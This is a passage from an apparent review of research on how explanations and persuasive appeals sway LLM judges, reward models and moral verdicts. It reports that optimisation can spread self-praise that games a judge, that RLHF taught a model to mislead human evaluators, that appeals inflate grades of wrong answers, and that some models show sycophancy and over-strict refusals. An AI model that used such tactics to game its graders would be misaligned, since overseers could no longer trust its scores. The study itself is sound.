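| Real: "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people asked for a small favour follow a script and agree if the request comes with any reason. When the favour is larger, they consider whether the reason is any good.

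The data are thin, since the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five people. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the standard error of that difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) at 14 percentage points and adds that an experiment with so many possible comparisons could easily produce one large difference by luck. With both sizes of favour combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points. The post also criticises popular accounts for saying that an empty reason works as well as a real one while leaving out the big favours, for which the empty reason made no difference.

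In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes reported three more experiments at copiers. Two of them, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, although the wording of the requests was not identical. In the other, people agreed less often when the asker said they did not want to wait than when the asker said they felt really sick, so people were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This much weaker claim gives little support to the idea that human raters will credit any reason they are given.

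Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran a larger experiment, closer to what raters do, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictional chatbot. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included links to sources or the explanation contradicted itself. The finding about contradictions is less certain because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained any.

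These participants seem to have paid some attention to content, but they were swayed by explanations that sounded right. The AI graders that Cai and colleagues tested were likewise swayed by plausible explanations but not by empty ones. This similarity doesn't prove that the graders inherited the weakness from people, and nobody trained a judge on the choices of Kim and colleagues' participants. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often favoured features that people mildly disliked, so imitation of human raters can't fully explain errors of that kind.

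### Claims that the judge can't check

A judge that can't test a claim can only assess how plausible it sounds, and a language model can easily write plausible text. If this causes overweighting, justifications should sway judges much less on questions the judges can answer themselves.

Cai and colleagues partly tested whether knowing the answer protects a judge from persuasion. They chose 70 easy questions about images, which their judges answered with 93.2% accuracy, and paired each with a deliberately wrong answer. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when shown them alone and 77% when a persuasive explanation was added. This 7-point drop was smaller than the drop of about 12 points on the harder main set, so knowing the answer seems to give a judge some protection. However, the wrong answers in the two sets also arose in different ways, which may explain some of the difference.

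The 84% means that these judges accepted about one wrong answer in six before anyone argued for it, even though they could nearly always answer the question themselves. A judge that can check an answer may still not do so when its task is to grade someone else's.

The legal experiment is, if anything, evidence for the opposite. Suttle and Lillis expected models to have learned less Irish law than American law, which might have made them easier to persuade on the Irish cases, but they were harder to persuade in 34 of 40 comparisons. However, the score in that experiment measures whether a judge favours the stronger of two advocates, and a judge that has learned little of the relevant law may be unable to tell which one is stronger. The result is therefore weak evidence about how such a judge would treat a single, unopposed justification.

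None of this directly addresses stated purposes, which a judge can't verify from the text however much it knows. To test whether the explanation applies to them, researchers would need to give the judge a way to check a purpose, such as confirmation of a person's employer, and see whether it then gave less weight to unconfirmed purposes.

### Why optimisation makes a rare weakness common

A judge that overrates justifications may do little harm on ordinary text, because few ordinary answers include self-praise. Suppose that one response in 1,000 includes a statement that it is complete, and that the judge always ranks such a response above the rest. If a developer generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that it includes the statement is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 0.1% for one response, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

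Training a policy on the scores has a similar effect, and the effect is lasting. Developers usually add a penalty that discourages the policy from drifting too far from the model they started with. The policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r / β)

where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Take a sentence that adds 0.8 points to any response, and let β be 0.1. Training to this optimum would multiply the odds of the sentence appearing by e^8, or about 3,000. A sentence that began in one response in 1,000 would end up in about three out of four. A bonus of 0.1 points would multiply the odds by only 2.7, so the damage depends heavily on how much the judge overrates the sentence and how weak the penalty is.

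A policy can learn to add a justification simply by producing one occasionally and receiving a higher score when it does. It doesn't need to understand the judge, and nobody has to intend the result. People who send harmful requests can do the same thing deliberately by trying many cover stories and sharing the ones that work, which could raise the share of malicious requesters making a claim from 20% towards 100%.

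Selection also makes the claim useless as evidence of quality. When the judge was trained, answers that claimed to be complete may have been better on average. Once every answer makes the claim, it no longer separates good answers from bad ones, but the judge keeps rewarding it until someone retrains or replaces the judge. The same process can fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a reward learned from human judgments of arguments. After training, human evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%.

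## Experiments on moral verdicts

In a large-scale test by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, four chatbots were slightly more likely to blame the narrator of a story about a quarrel when the narrator added a sentence like "I don't think I did anything wrong here". If training leads judges to overrate justifications, such sentences should make them blame the narrator less.

### What the added sentences did

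The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each of their 2,939 Reddit disputes in 11 ways. Six rewrites added a persuasive sentence. Three of these sentences favoured the narrator: a self-justification, a report that friends took the narrator's side, and a remark that the other party often behaved like this. The other three counted against the narrator: an expression of guilt, a report that other people blamed the narrator, and an admission of having done the same thing before. Three rewrites made trivial changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather. The last two changed the narration, one to a first-person account without Reddit slang and the other to the third person.

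GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten disputes. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the one the model gave most often in three readings of the original dispute.

| Model | Three readings of the original not unanimous (noise floor) | Flipped after trivial edits | Flipped after persuasive sentences | Flipped after change of narration |
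|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

The noise floor counts a dispute if any one of three verdicts disagreed with the others, while a flip compares a single new verdict with the majority, which is a less demanding test of consistency. DeepSeek V3 flipped less often than its noise floor, but this doesn't show that the persuasive sentences had no effect on it. The trivial edits are a better baseline because the researchers scored them in the same way as the persuasive sentences. Against that baseline, persuasion had a real but small effect, flipping an extra 3.3% of verdicts on average, from 2.4% for DeepSeek and Qwen to 4.8% for GPT-4.1.

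Self-justification raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points, an effect more surprising for its direction than its size. Reports that other people blamed the narrator raised the share by 4.3 points. Across all three kinds of favourable sentence, 1,404 verdicts changed from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 938 changed the other way. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since repeated readings of unaltered disputes produced 15 changes towards blame and 20 away from it.

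In one of the disputes, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asked him to make her an Earl Grey, and he gently tried to dissuade her. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. The rewrite replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models then blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a reason for distrust. This distrust would be sound if people in the wrong defend themselves more often than people in the right.

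The models may, however, have reacted to missing remorse rather than to the added defence. The rewriting instructions told Gemini to add a self-justifying sentence and to remove anything that contradicted it, such as "Maybe I was wrong". The rewrites cut the narrator's line about feeling bad for blowing up in one dispute and an open question in the tea dispute. Many people would think remorse relevant to blame. Adding the sentence only to disputes in which the narrator had expressed no doubt would separate the two effects. The study also had no human readers judge both versions, so we don't know whether people would have turned against the narrator too.

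### Why ambiguous disputes flip most

The model's verdicts flipped most often when it had originally blamed no one or everyone. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time and verdicts that everyone was at fault 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for verdicts against the narrator alone and 8.9% for verdicts against the other party alone. The ranking is more trustworthy than the figures, which are inconsistent with others in the paper. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of the original total, so these four rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the paper reports 12.4%. It also gives a second, lower flip rate of 30.2% for no-fault verdicts.

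A simple example explains the ranking. Suppose a model clears the narrator in 55 of 100 readings, and an added sentence lowers that to 45, which reverses the usual verdict. If the model started at 95, the same ten-point drop would leave the usual verdict unchanged. Even-handed verdicts are probably even easier to change, because they depend on treating two people alike, and a remark about either person can make the model favor one of them.

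To check this, the researchers had each model judge each of 200 disputes 15 times and measured how much its verdicts varied. Their fitted curves predicted that an edit would flip 15% to 25% of verdicts where a model was nearly unanimous and 35% to 55% where it was clearly divided. Some of this difference is noise. The flips still matter to the person asking, because 58% of them changed the verdict from clearing the narrator to blaming them, or the reverse.

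### Why the judging instructions mattered more

For a subset of the disputes, the researchers kept the story the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the text a developer sets before a conversation starts, changed 22.5%. When they sent the dispute without instructions and had another model classify the reply, 55.0% of verdicts changed.

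An added sentence is a small part of a text of a few hundred words, whereas the instructions determine what kind of answer the model produces. A model that must give its verdict first commits to it before writing anything about the other side. When asked to explain first, the models split the blame or absolved both parties in 20.5% of cases, up from 15.2%. With no instructions, they responded as advisers rather than judges. The share of replies blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. Across all the instruction changes, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 moved the other way. Changing the instructions therefore shifted verdicts in the narrator's favor overall, which self-justification had failed to do.

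The gap between instructions and added sentences is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. GPT-4.1 had given each of the four main verdicts to equal numbers of disputes in the subset, so fragile disputes made up a much larger share of it than of the full collection. The effect also varied widely between models. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's, about as many as the persuasive sentences did. The 55.0% also includes classification errors, because the model that sorted the free replies agreed with human readers on only about half of them when it chose among all five categories. It was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

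The largest figure in the table, 24.3%, has the same problem. When the researchers changed the narration, they also reworded the judging instructions and labels to match, so the new instructions may account for some of that figure.

Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering made little difference to the consistency of its verdicts. It gave the same verdict under all three structured sets of instructions in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it.

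### When a verdict ought to change

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that their persuasive sentences mix new evidence with rhetoric, so a changed verdict is not necessarily an error. A report that friends agree is weak evidence, since the friends have probably heard only one side. The bare assertion of innocence is the hardest of the six to defend as a reason for changing a verdict in either direction.

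There is also no answer key to show which of the two verdicts was wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions. Yet 75% of the 69 papers they surveyed score models against a reference answer, and only 15% check whether a verdict falls within reasonable bounds. Both verdicts on the tea dispute might fall within those bounds. The inconsistency would still be a problem for anyone relying on the model, because the outcome would depend on how they happened to end their story.

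Earlier research instead used cases where most people agree that a reason should change the verdict. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) wrote 148 short stories in which someone has a reason to break one of three rules, and compared models' answers with those of US residents. About 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the queue in a deli, but only 5% would let someone skip a queue because their flight leaves in three hours. Only 3% thought a man could break all his neighbour's windows for a hundred dollars, while 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to stop a stranger from killing his son.

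The third rule, which the researchers made up, tests whether a judge understands what a rule is for. A summer camp bans "cannonball" jumps into the pool because the splashes ruin the children's art. One girl is so small that her jumps are never loud, but they still make a big splash. Only 32% of people would let her jump, since her excuse has nothing to do with the purpose of the ban. A judge swayed by any excuse, relevant or not, would wrongly let her jump.

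The models of 2022 mostly made the opposite mistake of being too strict. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answered 64% of the questions correctly, and in 98.5% of its mistakes it forbade something that most people would allow. In 79% of its explanations, it cited the literal rule and ignored the special circumstances. When the researchers led it through questions about the purpose of the rule and about who would gain or lose, the share of its mistakes that were too strict fell to 67%. Accuracy rose only to 66%, however, because the model now made more mistakes that were too permissive.

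Delphi scored 61% on the same test, no better than a program that always answers no, and 98% of its mistakes were too strict. Yet it had earlier labeled genocide acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". Delphi was therefore not consistently lenient or strict, which fits the earlier suggestion that it had not learned which excuses are good enough for which acts.

Later models do respond to reasons of this sort. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then altered the descriptions by spelling out the benefit, describing the suffering vividly, or turning a stranger into a relative. Most of the resulting shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points toward breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the average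 shifts were similar, at 8 to 12 points.

Stating the benefit explicitly had the largest average effect of the three changes on the models and the smallest on the people. It is also the change most like a mitigating clause, since it adds words such as "to prevent greater loss of life" to a story that already implied the benefit. So a stated benefit can win approval where a narrator's claim of innocence does not, plausibly because the benefit concerns the act itself and the claim gives only the narrator's opinion of it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

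### What inside a model produces the verdict

Experiments on outputs can't show whether a clause affected a model's verdict through its content or its pleasant wording. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked inside 14 open-weight models for the parts that produce moral answers, to find out whether these parts respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct by a standard, or just to the word "morally".

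The researchers mainly used 227 pairs of short phrases, which five annotators sorted. Some pairs differed morally (comforting or mocking a crying child). Others differed by a standard of prudence, manners, taste or evidence (greeting or avoiding the host at a party). The rest described things that were good or bad without judging anyone's conduct. Each model completed the phrases with and without the word "morally" at the end, and the researchers recorded how strongly it preferred approving words to disapproving ones.

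The search focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved. They had already used a separate set of moral phrases to pick out ten influential heads in each model. Heads that specialised in morality should account for more of the movement on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence, but these heads did not. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

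Disabling these heads removed 18% to 23% of the models' preference for the better phrase on moral pairs, and slightly more on the other pairs about conduct. The heads also had much of the same effect on pairs that didn't involve anyone's conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle. In all 14 models, adding a single pattern of activity to the model's internal state made its verdicts more favourable on every kind of pair.

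The cue word clearly affected a different kind of component, called features, which are recurring patterns that a second, separately trained network picks out of a model's internal activity. The features that seemed to mark moral content mostly tracked the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. When "morally" followed, they were almost as active for a phrase about a harvest after steady rain as for a moral phrase. They were almost inactive when "Morally speaking" opened the sentence instead. But the features captured little of the difference between better and worse phrases, and the models needed the ten heads with or without the word, so this result doesn't mean the verdicts themselves were a reaction to one word.

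The findings suggest that clauses built from approving words could distort a model's verdicts. If a model uses much the same mechanism to register that happiness is good and that an act is acceptable, adding "if it makes everybody happy" might raise the verdict on the act simply because the clause mentions something good. This is a conjecture, since Liga and colleagues did not add approving clauses to bad acts, and a shared mechanism could still weigh the happiness against the harm correctly. Their models could also tell the standards apart, naming the one the annotators had chosen for 81% to 92% of the phrases. The models were small (1 to 14 billion parameters) and completed raw text outside any chat format, so the results may not carry over to a large chatbot reading a long story.

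### How this fits with the Delphi anecdotes

The Reddit experiment doesn't show that the weakness visitors found in Delphi has gone or reversed, because the models and inputs were different. Delphi was built to give short moral verdicts, while the Reddit experiment used general chatbots. A clause like "if it makes everybody happy" could be more than half of a query to Delphi, but the Reddit posts had at least 1,000 characters, so an eight-word sentence was at most about a twentieth of the text.

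The clauses also differ in that Delphi's visitors stipulated a happy outcome, while the Reddit narrators asserted their own innocence. A model could easily distrust a claim of innocence and still accept a stipulated outcome, and the results on stated benefits suggest that some do. To settle the question, an experiment would need to test the same models on both kinds of clause, each in short and long descriptions.

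### Newer models

The four chatbots in the Reddit experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The tests on newer models cover related questions.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, compared verdicts on Reddit disputes told by the user with verdicts on neutral third-person versions. A score of 0.5 means no net favour to the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. The older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means that the share of disputes in which the user's telling drew less blame was 12 percentage points larger than the share in which it drew more. The score measures only the net direction of the changes, so the newer models' apparent progress does not show that their verdicts were stable. A model that flipped a quarter of its verdicts, half in the user's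 favour and half against, would also score 0.5.

The instructions still affected Claude's score. It rose from 0.47 to 0.56 when the researchers told Claude to respond more receptively, meaning to acknowledge the user's point of view and disagree tactfully. When Claude instead wrote its answer first and then reworded it for tone, the score was 0.48. Settling on a verdict before softening the language seems to keep the change in tone from affecting the verdict.

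Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found a much larger effect when they changed the task. They asked seven models to comment on a narrator's conduct, then sent the same post as an ordinary user message with no request for an evaluation. Without the request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical verdicts, GPT-5 40.6% and Llama 3.3 46.3%. Few verdicts moved the other way. Isley and colleagues had found almost no effect, and the missing request to judge probably explains part of the difference. Removing that request had also produced the biggest change in the earlier Reddit experiment.

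This study also tested something close to a plea for sympathy by telling the models that the user had recently been feeling sad, lonely or distressed, which has no bearing on whether the user acted well in the dispute. Most models then withheld still more criticism. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of withheld criticism rose by 17 to 25 points. Mentioning the user's feelings can thus make a model more lenient, which an explicit claim of innocence failed to do, at least when the model is replying to that user and not grading a stranger.

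*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports a small test of five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewording a scenario left the verdict unchanged in at least nine of ten pairs. Turning on reasoning changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts over 100 scenarios. The models disagreed on 21 of the scenarios, mostly ones that philosophers also dispute. None of these three studies added a narrator's self-defence to a dispute, so they don't show whether it still backfires with current models.

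## Experiments on models that grade answers

Factual questions, unlike moral disputes, have known correct answers, so researchers can attach explanations to right and wrong answers and test whether the explanations make a judge's verdicts more accurate.

### The same answer with different explanations

The most carefully controlled experiment of this kind is JUPE, in which Cai and colleagues had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. Eight were open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and six were proprietary. The 180 questions in the main set concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered all the questions and wrote the explanations, most of which were 80 to 100 words long.

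The table shows the average share of answers that the judges rejected when the answers appeared alone and with each of five kinds of text.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation, written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace, written together with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite, using one of 41 techniques | 29.9% | 12.6% |
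| Empty text in the shape of an explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched reasoning trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain explanation cut the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, a reasoning trace by 13.8 and a persuasive rewrite by 12.5, so deliberate persuasion added nothing on average. Three AI raters scored how much rhetoric each technique used, and their scores did not correlate with the drop in rejections. Threats were the most rhetorical technique and dense factual detail the least, but they lowered rejections by similar amounts (15.2 and 14.4 points when the writer could see the image).

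Explanations also overturned confident verdicts. A judge called some wrong answers "definitely incorrect" when it saw them alone. When a relevant explanation came with them, it accepted 36% to 39% of these answers and called 23% of them "definitely correct". With the empty text, these figures were 10% and 7%, which roughly indicates how often such verdicts change without any support for the answer.

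The empty text made judges slightly stricter. They differed in this from people at a photocopier, who Langer and colleagues thought would credit anything that looked like a reason. The mismatched text made judges much stricter, and they rejected more than half of the right answers, even though they could still check them against the image. They treated an explanation of a different question as evidence against the answer, although it is irrelevant to whether the answer is right.

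The judges did use the images. When the researchers gave 11 of them a blank image, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition. But a visual cue could also mislead them. On a separate set of 120 questions about everyday photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone and 57.5% of those with a plain explanation. The rate fell to 50.3% when a red box on the photograph also marked the object that the answer named, even though the box shows only where the object is, not that it answers the question.

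### Telling leniency from poor discrimination

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become worse at recognising them, or it may have become more lenient towards all answers. Cai and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. The method assumes that a judge gives each answer a hidden plausibility score and accepts every answer above a cut-off. It also assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the curve for right answers is centred higher.

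The distance between the two centres is called d' (pronounced "d-prime"). A judge with a d' of 0 can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the centres, is called c. The judge leans towards accepting answers when c is negative and towards rejecting them when c is positive.

Both numbers follow from the rejection rates. Let CRR (correct rejection rate) be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and IRR (incorrect rejection rate) the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. The cut-off lies c + d'/2 above the centre for wrong answers and c − d'/2 above the centre for right answers, which gives

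z(CRR) = c + d'/2

z(IRR) = c − d'/2

Subtracting one equation from the other gives d', and averaging them gives c:

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ × [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The average rejection rates in JUPE work out as follows.

| | z(CRR) | z(IRR) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | z(42.4%) = −0.192 | z(23.3%) = −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | z(29.7%) = −0.533 | z(12.6%) = −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

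The judges were already lenient, and a plain explanation made them much more lenient but barely changed d'. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and then averaged them. On average, c fell by 0.39 and d' rose by 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the change in d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the average effect on discrimination could be zero.

Bayes' rule doesn't support this extra leniency. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a plain explanation for every answer, right or wrong, so having an explanation was no evidence that an answer was right. Flaws in the explanations might still have exposed wrong answers, but d' would then have risen clearly.

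Adding a plain explanation greatly shifted the cut-off for rejecting answers in the smallest judge, Qwen3-VL-2B, which could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. It rejected 67% of wrong answers and 61% of right ones when it saw them alone, but only 27% of wrong answers and 24% of right ones when they came with the explanation.

### Why overall accuracy hides the change

Without explanations, the average judge rejected about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted 64 of the 84 right ones, so 105 of its 180 verdicts were correct (58%). With plain explanations, it rejected 29 wrong answers and accepted 73 right ones. Its correct verdicts fell only to 102 (57%), because accepting nine more right answers offset most of the 12 additional wrong answers it accepted. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became 1.7 to 6.7 points more accurate even though its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8.3 to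 10.4 points.

The effect on accuracy depends on the share of answers that are right. If 90% of them were wrong, the same change in rejection rates would lower accuracy from 46% to 35%. If 90% were right, it would raise accuracy from 73% to 82%. A developer testing the judge on easy questions, where most answers are right, might therefore conclude that explanations help.

The judges' leniency also inflates the score of the model that wrote the answers. On average, the judges accepted 67% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers without explanations and 78% with plain explanations, although only 47% were right. On a leaderboard that relied on these judges, the model would gain 11 points by adding plain explanations and changing nothing else.

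### The judges that resisted

The open-weight judges were the most affected. Each kind of relevant explanation lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by about 20 percentage points. The share fell by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges. GPT-5.4 mini had one of the smallest drops, but its rate had little room to fall because it rejected only 17.7% of its own wrong answers to begin with.

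Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and between 63.5% and 67.7% with them, depending on the kind of explanation. Explanations moved its cut-off only slightly, and empty text moved it by almost the same amount. Mismatched text affected it less than it affected any other judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have given little weight to the content of the explanations.

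GPT-5.6 Luna went from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its d' rose by 0.50 with a plain explanation and by 0.29 with the empty text, so more than half of the first gain may be unrelated to the explanation's content. On the everyday photographs, Luna rejected fewer wrong answers with a plain explanation (70.8%) than without one (75.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 90.8% and 93.0% on those photographs, so its resistance looks more general. Both models ran at a temperature of 1, and chance may explain some of these differences, which are only a few answers.

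The researchers set the proprietary judges to reason as little as each service allowed, so judges that reason at length might do better, though results from six open-weight judges give little support for this. When these judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, explanations raised their ratings of wrong answers slightly less than when they gave the verdict directly. But their ratings were already higher without an explanation, and with a plain explanation they reached 73% of the maximum, compared with 70% for direct verdicts.

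The experiment may also understate the problem because its usual layout showed the judge the answer and the explanation as separate items, whereas a chatbot normally gives both in one piece of text. When the researchers merged them, explanations raised the same six judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 points when they were separate.

### Warnings added to the judge's instructions

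Cai and colleagues tested five remedies, each a single sentence added to the instructions, on ten of the judges. The table gives the average results when the judges saw persuasive explanations.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no remedy | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Told to be conservative about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
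| Told to find its own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Warned that the explanation may bias it | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| Warned that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Told to summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The instruction to be conservative worked best, but it recovered only 6.0 of the 15.8 points lost. Two judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, account for about three quarters of that gain. The other eight improved by an average of 2 points, and one of them, InternVL3.5-8B, got slightly worse.

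Even Gemma 3-12B, which showed the largest improvement, became stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After the instruction, it rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but it also rejected 24.8% of right answers, up from 9.8%. These rates give a d', a measure of how well the model separates right from wrong answers, of 0.64 both before and after. A developer could get much the same result by requiring a higher score before accepting an answer.

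The other remedies had equally uneven results. Asking for a summary first raised the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-VL-8B rejected from 15.7% to 31.1%, but lowered it from 25.8% to 15.8% for Gemma 3-12B. Telling a judge to find its own answer first is sensible but was barely tested here, because the judge was also told to output only the letter of its verdict, which left no room for working. Changing the instructions is the least invasive remedy, and researchers have also retrained judges, for example to reject empty openers.

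### General appeals attached to wrong mathematics

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested short appeals that could accompany almost any answer, whereas the relevant explanations in JUPE all discussed the question. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors for up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, and people checked them. Fourteen judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an appeal. The table covers the four judges that the paper reports in most detail. Each was tested on all six benchmarks, giving 24 comparisons per appeal.

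| What the appeal invoked | Comparisons in which the score rose | Average rise in those comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The effort put into the solution | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| The judge's own past verdicts | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
| The judge's identity as a logical model | 20 of 24 | 2.33% |
| An expert's approval | 18 of 24 | 2.49% |
| The judge's expertise (flattery) | 16 of 24 | 1.21% |
| Majority agreement | 11 of 24 | 1.41% |
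| Hardship (pity) | 7 of 24 | 0.89% |

These averages exaggerate the effect because they leave out every comparison in which the score fell or stayed the same. GPT-4o lowered its scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, when a solution included a claim that most people agreed with it. It also lowered them on five of the six when the writer asked for pity. It seems to have treated some appeals as a bad sign, like the chatbots that blamed narrators for defending themselves.

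The rises were small in absolute terms. The largest, 8.0%, took GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. The judges were already generous to wrong answers without persuasion, which is a more serious problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave wrong solutions to primary-school problems an average of 4.40 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 3.29, though some of this may be fair credit for correct steps.

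An explanation that discusses the question seems to raise scores much more than a general appeal does. In JUPE, plain explanations raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by 12.5% of the 0-to-10 scale. In the mathematics experiment, the strongest appeal, an appeal to past verdicts, raised Qwen2.5-72B's scores by an average of 0.13 points out of 5, or 2.6% of the scale. The tasks and judges differ, so the ratio between the two effects means little, but the direction fits the finding that empty text did not make the JUPE judges more lenient.

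Hwang and colleagues compared each altered solution with the original, not with a version containing neutral filler, so a little of the effect could come from added length. Length can't explain why appeals to pity and to majority opinion often lowered the score. Because all the scored solutions contained errors, the experiment can't show whether the models became more lenient in general or worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

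The researchers ran their follow-up tests on a single judge, Qwen2.5-14B. Appealing to both past verdicts and the judge's identity raised the judge's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, while appealing to past verdicts alone raised them by 1.6% to 3.4%. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, adding the appeal to past verdicts to one solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. Its loss rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so the appeal mostly turned ties into wins.

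Telling this judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals but not others, such as appeals to effort and identity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, because it often included the persuasive language in its justification for the score.

### Long reasoning traces

The reasoning a model writes before answering is much longer than the explanations in JUPE. The extra length might help a judge, since it gives more opportunities to find a mistake. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using 500 questions from each of four datasets, two of general knowledge and two of mathematics. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning, and said whether it was certain that the answer was correct.

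The table covers one of the general-knowledge datasets, Natural Questions, and two models that wrote the answers. Tu and colleagues report mistakes as shares of all answers, but the table shows them as shares of the wrong answers or of the right answers. Each cell gives the rate without the reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers accepted | Qwen3-8B's right answers rejected | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers accepted | DeepSeek-V3.1's right answers rejected |
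|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 23% → 91% | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 17% → 87% | 6% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 18% → 94% | 22% → 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% |

When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, seeing its reasoning made weak judges more lenient and strong judges stricter. Claude's verdicts were correct 84.0% of the time when it saw the reasoning, up from 75.8% when it didn't. Tu and colleagues take such improvements as a sign that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning to find errors.

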